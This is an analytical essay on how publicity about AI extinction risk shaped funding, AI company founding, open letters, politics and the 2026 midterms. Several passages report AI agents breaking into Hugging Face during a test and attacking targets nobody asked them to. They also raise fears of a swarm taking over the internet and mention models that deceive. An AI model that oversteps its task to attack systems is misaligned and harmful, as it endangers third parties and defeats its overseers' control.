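Industries do not always resist public concern. Oil companies fought climate rules that would shrink their main business, but Biogen accepted inspections and fees because it could still make its products, and British supermarkets profited from caution about GM crops. An industry probably will resist if the proposed remedy is for it to stop.

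The two experiments in public participation also had different results. Lay people in Cambridge allowed the research, while most of the people who came to "GM Nation?" wanted the crops banned. The Cambridge board questioned witnesses for months and knew that the council would probably follow its advice. Visitors to "GM Nation?" could come for an evening, and many doubted that ministers were listening. The Cambridge board was also considering laboratory work under strict rules, whereas "GM Nation?" concerned what people would eat. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

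Recombinant DNA also had the advantage that its dangers could show up in small experiments, so biologists could begin with strict rules and loosen them as the results came in. No one can test nuclear deterrence in a small experiment, and a country that waits to see how bad climate change becomes can't take back what it emits in the meantime.

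## What publicity has done for AI risk since 2000

People have publicised AI risk since 2000, and the results are a more direct test than analogies with other technologies of three predictions: that publicity recruits people and money, discredits the subject, and speeds up the development of AI. All three could be true. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and found them convincing. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and co-founded two other organisations concerned with existential risk. He also invested early in the AI company DeepMind and led the first large investment in Anthropic in 2021.

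In every episode, the effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of AI's progress. AI improved so much over these years that interest in its dangers would probably have grown without any campaign. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

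### The small institutes

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. It first aimed to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a few years Yudkowsky decided that a carelessly built one would probably kill everyone. The institute wrote for programmers and technology investors, and from 2006 it ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. His institute wrote mainly for academics.

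These efforts recruited very few researchers. As late as 2015, probably no more than 30 people in the world were studying existential risk from AI. But their small audience included some founders and investors. Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit and used the occasion to meet Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Thiel then invested in DeepMind, which Hassabis was founding with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

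In 2023, Sam Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. His reasons included that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but other accounts support the claim about DeepMind.

Nobody knows how much time DeepMind gained, but Hassabis would probably have found another investor fairly soon. He had wanted to build general AI for years, and after 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests easily, large companies were looking to buy firms like his.

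### Bostrom's book and the 2015 letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, argued that people should work out how to control a superintelligent system before anyone built one. The book is dense, but it became a bestseller, helped by Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico and then published a mild open letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who later took opposite sides on AI risk. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them.

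This is some of the clearest evidence that publicity can recruit researchers, because the funding came with the letter and the institute counted the applicants. But the count overstates the effect, since some applicants were presumably already doing similar work and described it in the funder's terms.

In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry into questions that an ordinary machine-learning team could study. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from covering up a mess instead of removing it. Amodei, who co-wrote the paper and co-founded Anthropic five years later, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the lack of easy answers during this period made him ask whether he should work in AI at all.

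Some researchers were scornful. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think-tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to AI "alarmists". Established researchers still took the grants and wrote the papers despite the ridicule.

### How worry about AI led people to start AI companies

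In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and praised Bostrom's book. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December the two men and others launched OpenAI. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the email became public through the lawsuit.

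Holden Karnofsky fears that people will take in that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous. Altman and Musk clearly understood both, but still decided to build it because they thought somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. A clearer warning would not have prevented this, and might have given them more reason to build it.

People in the safety field also funded some of the work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, hoping to influence how it handled safety, and Karnofsky joined its board. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019.

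Anthropic's founders had similar reasons for leaving OpenAI. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they hadn't felt OpenAI's leadership was taking their concerns seriously, so they "decided to go off and do this" on their own. In March 2023 Musk registered another company, xAI. He told an interviewer the following month that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because it would find them interesting.

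There is fairly good evidence that fear of AI helped start leading AI companies. Founders have a motive to describe their companies as a response to danger, because that sounds better than wanting to get rich, but Altman's email was private and he wrote it before OpenAI had anything to sell. The evidence that AI would have advanced more slowly without these companies is much weaker, because Google and others had the money and talent to continue.

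### The letter and the sentence of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute published a much blunter letter. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no leading company paused. Musk signed it, although he had registered xAI earlier that month.

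Researchers who worked on AI's present harms were hostile to the letter. It cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who responded by accusing the signatories of fearmongering and hype. The list of signatories briefly included LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, though neither had signed. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the signatories were asking for too little, and that countries enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Within a day or two, a reporter brought this extreme message to the White House by asking the press secretary about the article.

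In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement included no remedy, so the signatories did not have to give anything up.

Politicians responded quickly. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI safety summit, and in September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up a state institute to test advanced models. But Sunak was already interested in AI before the sentence appeared, having promised £100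 million for an AI taskforce in April. The pause letter or ChatGPT may have influenced him.

The most valuable new advocate that year was Hinton, who left Google in May to speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was a long way off and no longer did. By his account, he changed his mind because AI had improved, which suggests that *Superintelligence*, published nine years earlier, had not persuaded him.

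### The backlash

Wilson, an advocate of public outreach, complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that by early 2025 existential risk had mostly dropped out of major media conversations, and that even big developments in AI prompted little coverage of safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within five days, most journalists treated it as a corporate drama. Wilson thinks the remedy is a mass movement. In his pilot study, 79 of 100 people said that a short article had made them more worried about catastrophic risks, but 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives, and he had no comparison group.

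Governments had also changed their tone. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames some of the campaigners for the backlash against concern about AI risk. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He says they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and he thought a backlash was inevitable. People who fear publicity had predicted this, and Amodei himself takes the risk seriously. But he gives only his impression and names nobody. He also runs a company that the people he criticises want to stop, and calling them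 "doomers" is a form of boundary work. Other explanations for the backlash fit just as well, since the news moves on, Americans elected a president who opposed regulation, and investors were making a great deal of money.

Some warnings also encouraged governments to race. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that superintelligence was close and dangerous, and that America had to build it before China did. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It is unclear how far his essay influenced the commission, which had its own reasons to want to beat China.

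### The book and the statement of 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares demanded an international halt. They wrote for the general public as well as officials, and the book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, so support for a ban was not yet limited to one party.

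Neither the book nor the statement had any visible effect on AI companies over the following months. They may have influenced legislators more slowly. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The bill is stricter than the statement, which described conditions for lifting the ban. But the alarming incidents of summer 2026 came between the statement and the bill, and could have prompted the bill by themselves.

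### Laboratory staff ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day 1,134 employees of these companies signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, Nolan reported in *Fortune* (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

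Earlier letters were mostly requests to the companies, whereas this one came from people inside them and was addressed to the American government. The signatories asked for help with an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. No company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals.

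OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes its statement that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. The statement did not commit OpenAI to any immediate action.

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and later said that society might need time to prepare for each new level of capability. The breach probably persuaded many people to sign the letter, but the idea behind the letter was older. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and the letter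 made nearly the same point.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that the industry must slow down now because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, then agreements between companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first of these immediately.

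Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed slowing down to get alignment right, but did not want a handful of companies to control AI. Mark Zuckerberg objected to an industry-wide slowdown, and said Meta had delayed a product over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

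Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and that the world needed an immediate and indefinite moratorium (*The AI safety debate*).

Trump rejected the proposal. He first said slowing down would give China an advantage, then called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" two days after the essay appeared, according to Grech's blog post *Dario Is Right* (2026). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leaders on both sides could thus dismiss a warning about a shared danger as a trick that would help the other country.

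Trump's government had nevertheless intervened in the AI industry. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. Officials who reject talk of extinction may still accept restrictions for national security reasons.

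On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with proposals for legislation. According to Common Dreams, they included a possible wait of 60–90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposed a full pause because he thought it neither feasible nor desirable.

### Criticism of the people giving the warning

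In 2015, critics said the danger was too remote to worry about. By 2026, most of the hostility was about motives, and critics said companies exaggerated the danger to get rules that would hurt their competitors.

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, had made this charge well before the Hugging Face breach. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that praises him, he said in May 2025 that loss of control and job losses were legitimate worries but that people were exaggerating them beyond the evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, after the breach, he compared the proposed testing regime to the queue at an American driving-licence office. The breach doesn't seem to have changed his mind, even though it was the kind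 of evidence he had said was missing.

Conservative publications were ruder. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei "the most annoying CEO in the country". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argued that the outside bodies he wanted to supervise AI were full of his friends, investors and fellow effective altruists. It also pointed out that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The founder of a company that profits from AI does have a conflict of interest if his associates might supervise its competitors.

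People who want much more regulation raised the same objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and accepted that his concern might be genuine. But Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about, and he doubted that the industry should police itself.

These critics mostly attack the people who warn about AI risk, so their attacks don't show that publicity has discredited the warnings. The main exception is Trump, who has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". Earlier advocates worried that cranks would embarrass them, but in 2026 the more common problem was that the best-known advocates ran AI companies.

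### The midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress. AI had become an election issue, and two rival funding groups had spent more than $110 million between them, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First (not the polling firm of the same name), which Amodei helps to fund, wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light regulation.

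| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the percentages don't show that it was better at winning elections. Its best-known victory may also have harmed it. In June it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The defeat angered people who worry about AI safety, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after the company's employees protested.

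Voters' anger about AI had little to do with extinction. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes anger about data centres as the issue that helped Democrats in key races, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But it is uncertain whether even data centres affected the congressional results. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but even more said the same of corruption, the cost of living and other issues. Hendrycks's caution is believable because he runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk and would have liked to claim a victory.

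Extinction did come up in speeches. After winning in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI might end humanity. He used the warning to attack billionaires, which may help the issue with Democratic voters but harm it with others. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry, and most of the winners they name are Democrats.

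The partisan division isn't complete. Public First helped Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation anyway. Any federal law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so advocates are unlikely to get one if the issue becomes purely Democratic.

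### How much the field has grown

Counts of people working on AI safety all show growth, though they are rough because they rely on staff pages, social media profiles and guesses. Over 300 researchers now list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022.

| | Earlier | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety researchers | about 300 (2022) | about 600 | 26% |
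| People working on AI policy, advocacy and similar | about 100 (2022) | about 500 | 71% |
| Employees of OpenAI | about 300 (2021) | about 3,000 | 78% |

Some of the growth in the first two rows is there only because the later count covered more organisations. Models based on organisations' founding dates estimate growth of about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for other staff. The number of people in policy and advocacy seems to have grown faster from about 2023, when the two public warnings appeared, but ChatGPT had come out only months earlier and could also explain the change.

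The third row shows that safety research has grown quickly but is still tiny compared with the industry it studies. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that between 2017 and 2022, research on AI safety roughly quadrupled but made up only about 2% of AI research. The estimate used a broad definition of safety, so the share concerned with existential risk must have been smaller.

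A good reputation for safety also helps a company recruit people who build AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates say what Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race too. If both are right, the same publicity has spread good safety practices and sped up the race.

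This has divided the field. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between advocates who want to persuade developers to stop making AI more powerful and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. A campaign that sends talented people to Anthropic is a success for the second group and a failure for the first.

### Threats and violence

If people believe that a few companies are about to kill everyone, some of them may consider violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a small protest group. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It had expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers.

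Other organisations have also tried to keep their distance from violence. Yudkowsky's critics often quote his line about airstrikes as if he had called for terrorism. He has replied that he meant governments enforcing a treaty, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work. The distinction is real but easily lost in a headline. Early in 2025, newspapers linked several killings to the "Zizians", a small group that had split from the community around Yudkowsky's writings. The deaths had no clear connection with stopping AI, but the coverage often mentioned the group's beliefs about AI.

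An attack carried out for the cause could discredit it much faster than a bad argument could. In Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments, extreme tactics helped a movement's more moderate groups, but murder could have a very different effect.

### Campaigns, incidents and better AI

In 2023 neither Altman nor Amodei signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. Three years later both said that the industry needed to slow down. If campaigns caused the change, it should be possible to show that they had an effect beyond that of the improvement in AI and the incidents of 2026.

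Amodei gives the campaigns little credit. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because AI models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, and studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could use a pause to study models that misbehaved. His account supports those who thought the 2023 campaign was premature, but he has a personal interest in it because it justifies his decision not to sign.

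The request had changed too. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop immediately, whereas in 2026 Amodei asked for a slower pace, checked by evaluators. Anthropic had also moved from behind OpenAI to ahead of it, and a company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that everyone complies with. So much differed between the two years that nobody can say how much any one difference changed the executives' views.

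The evidence about OpenAI's behaviour is a little better. OpenAI did not pause in response to a letter with 30,000 signatures, but after its own agents broke into another company, it temporarily slowed its work and paused its largest planned training run of one kind. Publicity alone can't explain why it acted differently in the two cases.

Earlier campaigning probably affected how people responded to the incident. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter. He named METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as a possible source of evaluators. METR grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, founded in 2021. Without that earlier work, there might have been nobody qualified to send into the companies, and managers might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure.

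Alberto gives three reasons the September essay was well received: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made safety concerns mainstream, AI agents had hacked real organisations, and China seemed too far behind to benefit from a slowdown. Only the resignation was publicity, and it came about two months after the hacking, when people already had a reason to listen, so its effect can't be separated from that of the hacking.
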